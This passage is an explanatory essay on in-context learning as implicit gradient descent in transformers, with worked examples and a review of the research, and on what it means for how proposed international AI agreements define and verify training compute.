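# In-context learning as implicit optimization, and what it means for legal definitions of AI training

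## How models are trained, how they are run, and why a treaty needs the difference

In-context learning happens when examples or information in the prompt improve a language model's performance on a task without changing the numbers stored inside the model. For instance, two methods often work for sorting customer reviews into praise and complaints. One is to train a model further on thousands of labelled reviews, which changes its stored numbers. The other is in-context learning, where the user pastes six labelled reviews into the prompt, followed by an unlabelled seventh for the model to sort.

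Since 2022, several groups of researchers have argued that a network can, while reading a prompt, carry out a version of the procedure engineers use to train networks. The argument began as machine learning theory, but it matters to lawyers and diplomats because some proposed international agreements on AI would restrict the training of new models while allowing people to keep using existing ones. Such an agreement depends heavily on how it defines training.

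### Training a single weight

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), has 175 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output.

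The smallest possible network has one weight $w$ and outputs $w$ times the input $x$. Suppose it should triple the input, and the weight starts at 1. The only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. The forward pass gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is wrong by 4. A loss function turns this error into a single number for training to reduce. With half the squared error, a common choice, the loss is ½ × (2 − 6)² = 8.

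The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Here the gradient is the error times the input, (2 − 6) × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that increasing the weight slightly would reduce the loss. Gradient descent updates the weight by subtracting the gradient multiplied by a learning rate, a small number that the engineer picks. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, and the loss has fallen to 2.88. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3.

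Real training uses many examples and many weights. For $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a whole matrix of weights $W$, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write the same step as

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each example contributes its error multiplied by its input, and the contributions add up.

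Suppose a network has two layers, where a first weight turns the input into an activation, $h = w_1x$, and a second turns that into the output, $w_2h$. The gradient for $w_2$ is the error times $h$, and the gradient for $w_1$ is the error times $w_2$ times $x$. The calculation starts from the error at the output and works back towards the input, which is why it is called backpropagation. It also uses activations from the forward pass, so training software has to keep them or compute them again, while software that only runs the model can discard most of them.

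The optimizer is the part of the program that uses gradients to change the weights. The simplest optimizer is plain gradient descent. When Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), they used an optimizer called Adam, which also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and uses these to set the size of each change. A forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update together make a training step. Their smaller model trained for 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and each step covered roughly 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of source text and as many of translation.

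For most language models, the loss measures how poorly the network predicted the next token. Pre-training adjusts the network to reduce this loss over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task.

### Running a transformer

Inference means using a model to produce outputs. In an ordinary language model, it consists only of forward passes. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, then the serving software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

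A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector $e_i$ by three matrices of stored weights and so obtains a query $q_i = W_Qe_i$, a key $k_i = W_Ke_i$ and a value $v_i = W_Ve_i$. To update token $j$, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $j$ itself. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function by the name of softmax converts the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values in those proportions:

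$$\text{output}_j = \sum_{i \le j} \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{k_i \cdot q_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. If there are two tokens and their scaled scores are 2.2 and 0, the shares are about 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is about 0.9 times the first value plus 0.1 times the second. The layer multiplies this output by another weight matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these calculations in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own matrices.

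The shares are activations, although the literature usually calls them "attention weights". The layer computes new ones for every prompt, whereas the stored weights $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ stay the same for all prompts.

The second part of a layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In the original design it computes $\max(0,\,xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$, adds a stored vector $b_1$, sets negative entries to zero, then multiplies the result by another matrix $W_2$ and adds another stored vector $b_2$. The MLP processes each token separately, using the same matrices for all of them, so information about the rest of the prompt can reach it only through attention.

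Because no token's computation uses later tokens, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows. Serving software therefore stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation and differs from user to user, though all users share the weight matrices that produce its contents. The software ordinarily discards the cache some time after the conversation ends.

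### Learning from a prompt

Given the prompt "bread: pain, apple: pomme, house: maison, dog:", a capable language model will continue with "chien". If the three pairs are instead "bread: pan, apple: manzana, house: casa", the same model will continue with "perro", without any retraining. The new pairs supply different keys and values, which attention mixes into the vector of the last token, and this changes the word the model produces.

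The term "in-context learning" comes from the GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues described two nested loops. In the outer loop, pre-training changes the weights by gradient descent and the model acquires a broad set of skills. They used the term for the inner loop, in which the trained model uses those skills to adapt to the task in the prompt, and this happens "within the forward-pass upon each sequence". A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, which was usually 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens.

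Examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. Few-shot prompting did poorly on other tests, including a set of hard problems about whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

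Even then, it was fair to ask whether this was learning. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one from its pre-training, and their term covers both. They did insist that no gradient update took place. That became the textbook distinction. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), fine-tuning requires changing the model through gradient computation, while in-context learning does not.

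### Why a limit on training needs the distinction

The most detailed draft agreement of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Existing services could keep running under supervision, and the draft presents this continued use of their chips as a reason for states to join.

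Simply counting operations cannot enforce such a rule, because inference uses operations too. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per weight per token, and a full training step takes about six. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of pre-training, therefore took a little over 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which is under the ban and over the monitoring threshold. Running it takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it would use 10²⁴ operations after serving just under three trillion tokens, without any change to its weights. If the limit covered all computation, heavy use alone could make a model illegal.

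The two activities also share hardware. The same GPUs can train a model in the morning and serve it in the afternoon, so an inspector cannot determine what the chips in a building are doing by counting them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The method works only if somebody can tell which of the explained hours were training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this task workload classification.

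States have a strong reason to want training reliably distinguished from running a model. A government that holds back while a rival trains in secret gives up an advantage for nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival powers may refuse limits unless they can check each other's compliance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early proposal that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later compare them with the operator's account of the training run. This design assumes that training leaves its results in the weights.

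Permitting inference makes sense only while the existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm through use alone, governments would have to control its use as well, by more invasive means.

### The appeal of a test by mechanism

An inspector could sort chip-hours by purpose, counting as training whatever the operator did to improve a model, but operators can lie about their purposes. The case for sorting by result is stronger because the agreement is about capable systems. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they settle for counting operations because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

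A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, and inference lacks the last two. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used this difference to detect training. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single GPU and could separate training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The optimizer update stood out most. The chip's electrical activity briefly goes quiet during the update, probably because it spends its time moving numbers in and out of memory. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, defines training by the same update, so that a five-second window of the recording counts as training if and only if it contains at least one complete optimizer update.

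The rule is so clear that two inspectors with the same logs should reach the same verdict, whatever they think of the operator's motives. Engineers can check a program against the rule before running it, which they could not do if legality depended on how capable the model turned out to be. The rule also applies to something a computer does, which takes time and uses power, so an instrument outside the operator's control may be able to detect it.

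However, the instrument may not detect exactly the activity that the law names. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of a whole facility, where training alternates about once a second between heavy computation and an exchange of gradients among the chips. Their detector looks for that cycle, and they say it detects a periodic schedule, "not training itself", so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off. Better meters might fix that, but they would not resolve a concern that Baker and colleagues raise about technical rules in general, that states can verify compliance with a rule and still not know whether the rule addresses the danger they had in mind.

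In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) described in-context learning, in which a language model learns from examples in its prompt, as "implicit finetuning". Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on such examples within a forward pass. Under Kimpson's definition, this computation is not training, because no optimizer runs and the stored weights don't change. If a forward pass can do with a set of examples what a training step does with them, it is unclear what a test for backward passes and weight updates excludes.

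## How an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues is short enough to check by hand. Suppose a prompt lists inputs with their correct outputs and ends with a test input whose output is missing. We could predict the missing output by fitting a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight matrix $W$, and could improve that model with a step of gradient descent on the listed examples. The construction supplies stored weights with which a single attention layer makes the same prediction as the updated model within a forward pass.

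### The four matrices

The layer departs from the standard transformer in two ways. Each token holds an input and its output together, as one vector $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, whereas text would put them in separate tokens. The layer also leaves out the softmax and uses the raw dot products of keys and queries, a simplification that researchers call linear attention. With $N$ examples in the prompt, it updates token $j$ by

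$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_j)$$

where $P$ is the projection, the matrix that multiplies the output of attention before the layer adds it to the token. The matrices are, in blocks,

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged), $W_0$ is the linear model's weight matrix before the step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

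The key matrix keeps the input and blanks out the output, so $k_i = (x_i, 0)$. The query matrix does the same, and the score $k_i \cdot q_j$ is therefore the dot product of the two inputs, $x_i^Tx_j$. The value matrix produces $v_i = (0,\; W_0x_i - y_i)$, which is the error that the initial linear model makes on example $i$. With these substitutions, the output half of token $j$ changes by

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^Tx_j) \;=\; \left[\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^T\right]x_j \;=\; -\Delta W\,x_j$$

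The first two expressions differ only in their brackets. On the left, the layer first multiplies the inputs with each other to get attention scores. On the right, each error is first multiplied by its own input, and the sum in square brackets is the gradient descent update $\Delta W$ with its sign reversed, which completes the proof.

The test token has no known output, so its output slot starts with $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$, the negative of the initial model's prediction. The layer changes this to $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$. The transformer's final matrix can then multiply this by −1 to give the updated model's prediction.

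This calculation needs no backward pass, because the gradient of a linear model depends only on the errors and the inputs, and both are available in the forward pass. If the linear model were replaced by one with two layers, computing the gradient would require backpropagation, which the construction cannot do. The learning rate and the starting weights $W_0$ are stored in the matrices $P$ and $W_V$, so ordinary training has to find good values for them before anyone writes the prompt.

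### A worked example

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule "double the input", and the test input is 3. The initial weight is 0 and the learning rate is 0.2.

Ordinary gradient descent first computes the model's errors. With a weight of 0, the model outputs 0 for both examples, so the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input and averaging gives a gradient of (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 2 = −5. The weight moves to 0 − 0.2 × (−5) = 1, and the prediction for an input of 3 becomes 3.

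In the attention layer, the values are −2 and −4, the keys are 1 and 2, and the test token's query is 3. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the values weighted by these scores sum to (−2 × 3) + (−4 × 6) = −30. The projection multiplies this sum by 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, and the layer adds the result, −3, to the test token's output slot, which held 0. Flipping the sign gives a prediction of 3, the same as before.

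The layer also changes the example tokens. The first token's output falls from 2 to 1 and the second's from 4 to 2. These are the residuals, the correct answers of 2 and 4 minus the 1 and 2 that the updated model predicts with a weight of 1. Fitting the original answers from a weight of 1 is the same problem as fitting the residuals from a weight of 0, so a second layer with identical matrices can take another step. Its values are −1 and −2, its sum for the test token is −1 × 3 − 2 × 6 = −15, and it adds 1.5 to the prediction. The prediction rises to 4.5, which corresponds to a weight of 1.5. Gradient descent gives the same weight, since the gradient at a weight of 1 is (−1 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 2 = −2.5 and the step is 0.5.

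| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output slot, example with input 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output slot, example with input 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Output slot, test token with input 3 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Prediction (sign flipped) | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Implied weight | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each further layer would halve the remaining distance to the correct weight of 2.

The test token must not count as one of the examples. Including it in the first layer would do no harm, because its value there is 0. In the second layer its slot holds −3, and including its key and value in the sum would lower the prediction to 1.8. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore exclude it, which they describe as a minor deviation from full attention.

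The computer never stores 1.5 as a weight. An observer can infer it only from the model's behaviour. When the test input rises from 3 to 4, the prediction rises from 4.5 to 6. The 1.5 reflects an implicit weight update, a change of weights that would have the same effect as the prompt but that the hardware never computes.

### What training finds when nobody sets the weights

Choosing these matrices by hand doesn't show that training would find them. The evidence on whether it does comes from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial regression problems.

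In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues devised the set-up that much later work adapted. For each prompt, they drew a random weight vector with 20 entries and some random inputs, and computed each output as the dot product of its input and the weight vector. A transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters then had to predict each output from its input and the input-output pairs before it. The training data contained no text. Because every prompt had its own weight vector, the model could not simply store the answer.

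With 20 examples in the prompt, the trained model's normalised squared error was 0.02, and with 40 it was 0.0006. Least squares, the standard exact method, reaches zero error with 20. Memorising the 32 million weight vectors used in training cannot account for the model's accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2. Other transformers they trained the same way could fit small neural networks and decision trees from examples in the prompt.

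These scores don't show which algorithm the transformer uses, but one comparison rules out the simplest candidate, a single gradient step from zero weights with a learning rate of 1. Garg and colleagues tested a crude method that estimates the weight vector by averaging each input times its output. That average is exactly the result of this gradient step, and the 12-layer transformer did far better.

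Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that matched their theory much more closely, a single layer of linear attention with combined tokens. Each problem had 10 examples with 10-dimensional inputs, and every training step used 2,048 new problems. They then compared the trained layer with the hand-built one, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 problems. On another 10,000 problems, the two layers had the same loss and implied almost identical linear models.

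Two different algorithms can give similar outputs, so stronger evidence came from comparing the weights and testing the layer outside its training conditions. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^TW_Q$ affect what a linear attention layer computes, and a constant factor can move from one product to the other without changing the result. After von Oswald and colleagues corrected for that factor, the trained matrices visibly resembled the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. The trained layer also failed under the same conditions as gradient descent. When the inputs were larger than in training, the learning rate was too high and the loss of both rose sharply. Both also diverged when the researchers applied their updates repeatedly, but kept improving for 50 rounds when the researchers scaled the updates to 0.75 of their size.

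The evidence for this one-layer model is about as strong as such evidence gets, but the result depends on variety in the training data. The layer did not match gradient descent when trained on a fixed set of only 128 problems, but matched it almost perfectly when trained on sets of more than about 2,000.

Deeper trained transformers, with two or five layers of linear attention, beat the same number of plain gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant they named GD++. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because one learning rate has to suit every direction. In GD++, each layer also transforms the inputs by $x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^T)x_j$, where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. This evens out the variation and speeds up the descent. The agreement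 was again close, but for the five-layer model the researchers had to fit ten numbers, a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. Averaging that model's trained and constructed weights also no longer preserved the loss.

### Putting back the parts of a standard transformer

The simplifications matter, since a deployed language model has none of them. Von Oswald and colleagues restored several of the missing parts in turn.

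One layer with a single softmax head could not match a gradient step because softmax uses the exponential of each score, which is roughly $1 + a$ for a small score $a$. The 1 adds an unwanted contribution from every example. A second head can subtract this contribution, and the trained two-head layer learned two sets of weights that nearly cancelled in this way. It came much closer to gradient descent but still did not match it. LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector before attention, also reduced accuracy and the resemblance to gradient descent.

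If inputs and outputs are in separate tokens, as they would be in text, the model needs an extra layer. One attention layer can provably copy each output into the token of its input, producing the combined tokens the construction needs. A two-layer model trained on separate tokens matched the loss of one gradient step, not two, which is consistent with the first layer copying and the second performing the gradient step. Just before the loss fell to that level, each token's vector after the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. Training took about ten times as long as with combined tokens and worked only with softmax in the first layer.

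Adding an MLP lets the method fit nonlinear functions. If the MLP first turns each input $x$ into richer features $m(x)$, attention can take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, giving the model ten points in each prompt. The trained model's curves before and after the attention layer were much like those of an MLP before and after one gradient step on its last layer.

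Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, investigated the same hypothesis in parallel and kept the standard architecture throughout. Their construction is more cumbersome because it uses a chain of ordinary layers, including MLPs, to take one gradient step on one example. They also proved that a transformer can apply the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an exact regression solution one example at a time without gradient descent.

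They then trained transformers of various sizes and compared the models' predictions with those of textbook methods. The main model had 16 layers and worked on 8-dimensional problems with 40 examples. Its predictions nearly coincided with those of ordinary least squares for almost any number of examples, and matched one step of gradient descent much less closely. When they added noise to the outputs, the closest match was ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. The best-fitting penalty was the one that Bayesian statistics gives for that amount of noise.

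The method a model most resembled depended on its depth. Models with a single layer were closest to one step of gradient descent, although Akyürek and colleagues note that even this fit was poor in absolute terms. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. The match with least squares is weak evidence that the deeper models use gradient descent. Gradient descent reaches the least squares answer if it runs long enough, but so do other methods, including the Sherman–Morrison update.

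To study how the model reaches its answer, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from the model's activations. On 4-dimensional problems, the probes could recover the sum of each input times its output by about layer 7, and the fitted weight vector by about layer 12. A regression algorithm would be expected to compute them in this order. But gradient descent and the exact methods both use these quantities, so finding them doesn't show which method the model uses. The model also encoded them in a nonlinear way that neither construction predicts. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

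All these models were trained on prompts already arranged as examples with answers. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language modelling by training on next-token prediction, using sequences of number vectors $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$ in place of text. In the simplest case, each sequence has its own hidden matrix, which turns each vector into the next. Each neighbouring pair therefore serves as an example, with $s_t$ as the input and $s_{t+1}$ as the answer. The model can estimate the matrix by reducing the squared error over the pairs so far. The title borrows a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for an optimiser that training produces inside a model.

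Von Oswald and colleagues predict that early layers will join neighbouring tokens, since a gradient step needs input and answer in one place. In trained transformers with seven softmax layers, MLPs and LayerNorm, a linear probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but did much worse on vectors further back. When the task hid part of each state, so that a good prediction needed a longer history, the probe could also recover earlier vectors. This supports the account without proving it, because other algorithms would also need neighbouring tokens together. A token in a sequence model can only use earlier tokens, and under that restriction a stack of the one-step layers no longer performs ordinary gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues propose that most of the layers instead transform the inputs, after which a single gradient step gives nearly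 the exact solution.

### Theorems about the best possible weights

Experiments cover only models that people have trained. A few theorems about very simple transformers describe the global minimum, which is the set of weights with the lowest possible average loss.

The plainest result is in Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. It assumes one layer of linear attention with a single head and no MLP. The inputs and the hidden weight vector come from a standard normal distribution, in which every direction varies equally and independently, and the outputs may include normally distributed noise. Under these assumptions, every global minimum makes the prediction

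$$\hat{y} = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_i^Tx_{\text{test}}$$

for a particular learning rate $\eta$. This is one gradient step from zero weights, and with two examples and $\eta = 0.1$ it is the first layer of the worked example.

The proof relies on the fact that one linear attention layer cannot compute the best predictor for these problems, ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix built from all the inputs. The layer can only add up products of its inputs, and the best approximation it can compute this way is the gradient step. Mahankali and colleagues proved that, under mild symmetry assumptions, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model when the true outputs come from a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, even though a linear model cannot fit the data.

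Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, dropped the assumption that all directions vary equally. The best single layer then takes a preconditioned step, meaning that it multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix so that each direction has its own step size. If direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ and the prompt has $n$ examples, the step size is

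$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Suppose the inputs have two directions, with variances of 9 and 1. For prompts with 1,000 examples, the step sizes are about 0.11 and 0.99, close enough to 1/9 and 1 to cancel the difference in variance almost completely. For prompts with 10 examples, they are about 0.09 and 0.48. The second term in the formula makes the steps smaller when there is little data, much as the penalty in ridge regression shrinks its estimates. Training has to set these step sizes in the stored weights in advance, based on the distribution of problems it draws on.

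The guarantees are weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues proved that if most entries of each layer's matrices are zero in a certain pattern, $L$ layers perform exactly $L$ preconditioned steps of gradient descent. For two layers of this kind, with some further symmetry, they showed that a version of gradient descent is the global minimum of the loss. For more layers, they could show only that it corresponds to a critical point, where the loss is locally flat and training might stop, but where the loss need not be at its lowest. In their experiments with three layers, the loss at these points was close to zero, so they suspect that the points are global minima.

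A global minimum also matters little if training never reaches it. Mahankali and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training does reach one in the one-layer case under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

These theorems may not carry over to larger models. In the one-layer case, the gradient step is the best solution because the layer is too weak for anything better, and a large transformer is less constrained. Mahankali and colleagues reply that a large model has to handle many tasks at once, so it may still have little capacity for any one of them. That is a reasonable argument for studying weak models, but nobody has measured how much capacity a language model has available for a given prompt.

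### Softmax attention and classification

Language models choose among a fixed set of tokens, which is closer to classification than to regression. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended the construction to classification and restored the softmax. In their main experiment, a prompt contains 100 points on a sphere, each with one of five labels, and the model has to label one more point. The labels follow hidden rules that change with every prompt.

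With linear attention, little changes. A classifier that starts from zero weights gives all five classes the same probability, and one gradient step on the usual classification loss raises the score of each class by a sum of dot products like the one for regression. With softmax attention, the prediction for a test point $x$ is instead

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\left(c\;\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{x_i \cdot x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i \cdot x/\sigma^2}}\right)$$

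where $y_i$ marks the class of example $i$, and $c$ and $\sigma$ are constants that training sets. The exponential in the numerator is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. Kernel gradient descent fits a linear model to transformed versions of the points, which allows it to draw curved boundaries between classes, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The denominator acts as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt, because it makes the step smaller when many examples lie near the test point. The derivation requires all the points to have length 1.

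Dragutinović and colleagues then trained one-layer models and compared them with this formula on 512 prompts. On each prompt, the trained model and the formula gave nearly the same loss and nearly the same probability for the correct class. Some trained models instead attended to the examples furthest from the test point and ruled out those labels. Softmax attention beat linear attention on this task, mostly because training could adjust $\sigma$. Softmax hindered a gradient step in the regression experiments, but it is useful here if one accepts a broader notion of gradient descent.

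A sceptic may find that notion too broad. The formula combines the examples' labels, giving more weight to closer examples. Statisticians have used this method, called kernel smoothing, since the 1960s, and it can be described without gradients. Von Oswald and colleagues concede that a single gradient step from zero weights is the same calculation as kernel smoothing. They argue that the two descriptions differ only with several layers, when each layer works on the residuals left by the previous one, as in the worked example. Dragutinović and colleagues studied one layer without an MLP and leave deeper models to future work.

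The trained models in all these studies were small. Their designers gave them a new regression or classification problem in every prompt, so a model with no built-in way of learning from examples would have failed. Under those conditions, transformers can and often do contain an algorithm that works like gradient descent. The match is closest for one layer of linear attention and looser for anything that resembles a standard transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues conjecture that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms, but they expect their findings on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Other researchers dispute the conjecture.

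## Whether language models trained on text learn from prompts this way

In the regression experiments, researchers trained transformers only on lists of examples with answers. Language models learn mostly from ordinary text, where such lists are rare, but they still learn to use them. In 2022 Dai and colleagues argued that gradient descent explains this ability too, because a GPT model implicitly fine-tunes itself as it processes the examples in its prompt. They supported the claim with algebra and with measurements on real models.

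### Attention rewritten as a change of weights

The algebra uses the identity behind the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. Suppose gradient descent changes the weights of a linear layer from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$. The layer's output for a new input then changes by exactly the output of linear attention, where the query is the new input, the keys are the training inputs, and the values are the errors multiplied by minus the learning rate.

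Dai and colleagues applied this identity in the opposite direction, starting from the attention of an existing model. Let $X'$ hold the token vectors of the examples and $X$ those of the question that follows them. Without the softmax and the scaling factor, the output for a query $q$ splits into two parts:

$$W_VX(W_KX)^Tq + W_VX'(W_KX')^Tq = (W_{ZSL} + \Delta W_{ICL})\,q$$

$W_{ZSL}$ (ZSL is short for zero-shot learning) produces the layer's output when there are no examples, and the examples contribute $\Delta W_{ICL}$. The combined output has the same form as that of an updated linear layer, $(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x$, so Dai and colleagues call the examples' value vectors "meta-gradients" and the process implicit fine-tuning.

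The fact that attention can be written as a weight update is little evidence that a model learns by gradient descent. Suppose an example token has a key of 2 and a value of 3, and the query is 5. Attention adds 3 × (2 × 5) = 30 to the output. Raising a weight by 3 × 2 = 6 and multiplying it by the query adds the same amount. The two match whatever the 3 represents, but in gradient descent it has to be an error, and von Oswald and colleagues had to choose their value matrix carefully to make it one. The algebra of Dai and colleagues holds for any value matrix, including a random one in a model that has learned nothing. The layer also computes their "initial weights" $W_{ZSL}$ from the question's own tokens, so these are not stored weights. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects on similar grounds that the claim is true only by definition.

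A second weakness is that Dai and colleagues drop the softmax. They acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complicated way, and newer research suggests that the difference matters for ordered data such as text. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied regression prompts in which neighbouring inputs resemble each other. If the test input is unrelated to the examples, the only effect of this correlation is to make the prompt act like a shorter one. By the paper's formula, 100 noise-free examples with moderate correlation can be equivalent to only 50 independent ones. If the test input also resembles the inputs just before it, the model can use the resemblance. Softmax attention benefited far more from this than linear attention did, an advantage that the theory of linear attention does not capture.

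### What the similarity scores measured

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews and sorting news by topic. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same examples, changing only the key and value matrices. They trained on the examples one at a time, in the order of the prompt, and used each example once.

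The first score measures how often prompting with examples also corrected the questions that a model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. It was 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Some of this overlap is expected, because prompting was more accurate overall than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all questions correctly with examples in its prompt, so its 91.8% on the questions that fine-tuning had corrected doesn't show that the methods are especially similar. On two of the other tasks, the overlap was well above prompting's overall accuracy.

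The other scores compared activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and about 0 when their directions are unrelated. The changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to the attention layers' outputs had an average similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, while random changes scored about 0. With prompting, the attention scores among the question's tokens were also more like those of the fine-tuned model (0.44 and 0.43) than those of the original (0.34 and 0.36). When the researchers ranked the example tokens by how much attention they received under each method, the rankings had a correlation of about 0.2.

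Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined these scores on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the comparison of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before computing how it changed. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and let prompting and fine-tuning add two unrelated random vectors, $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so both new outputs are twice as long as $z$. After the scaling, the changes point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$. They now share the term $-z$, and their cosine similarity is

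$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert \cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{1}{4}$$

So two unrelated changes can score 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

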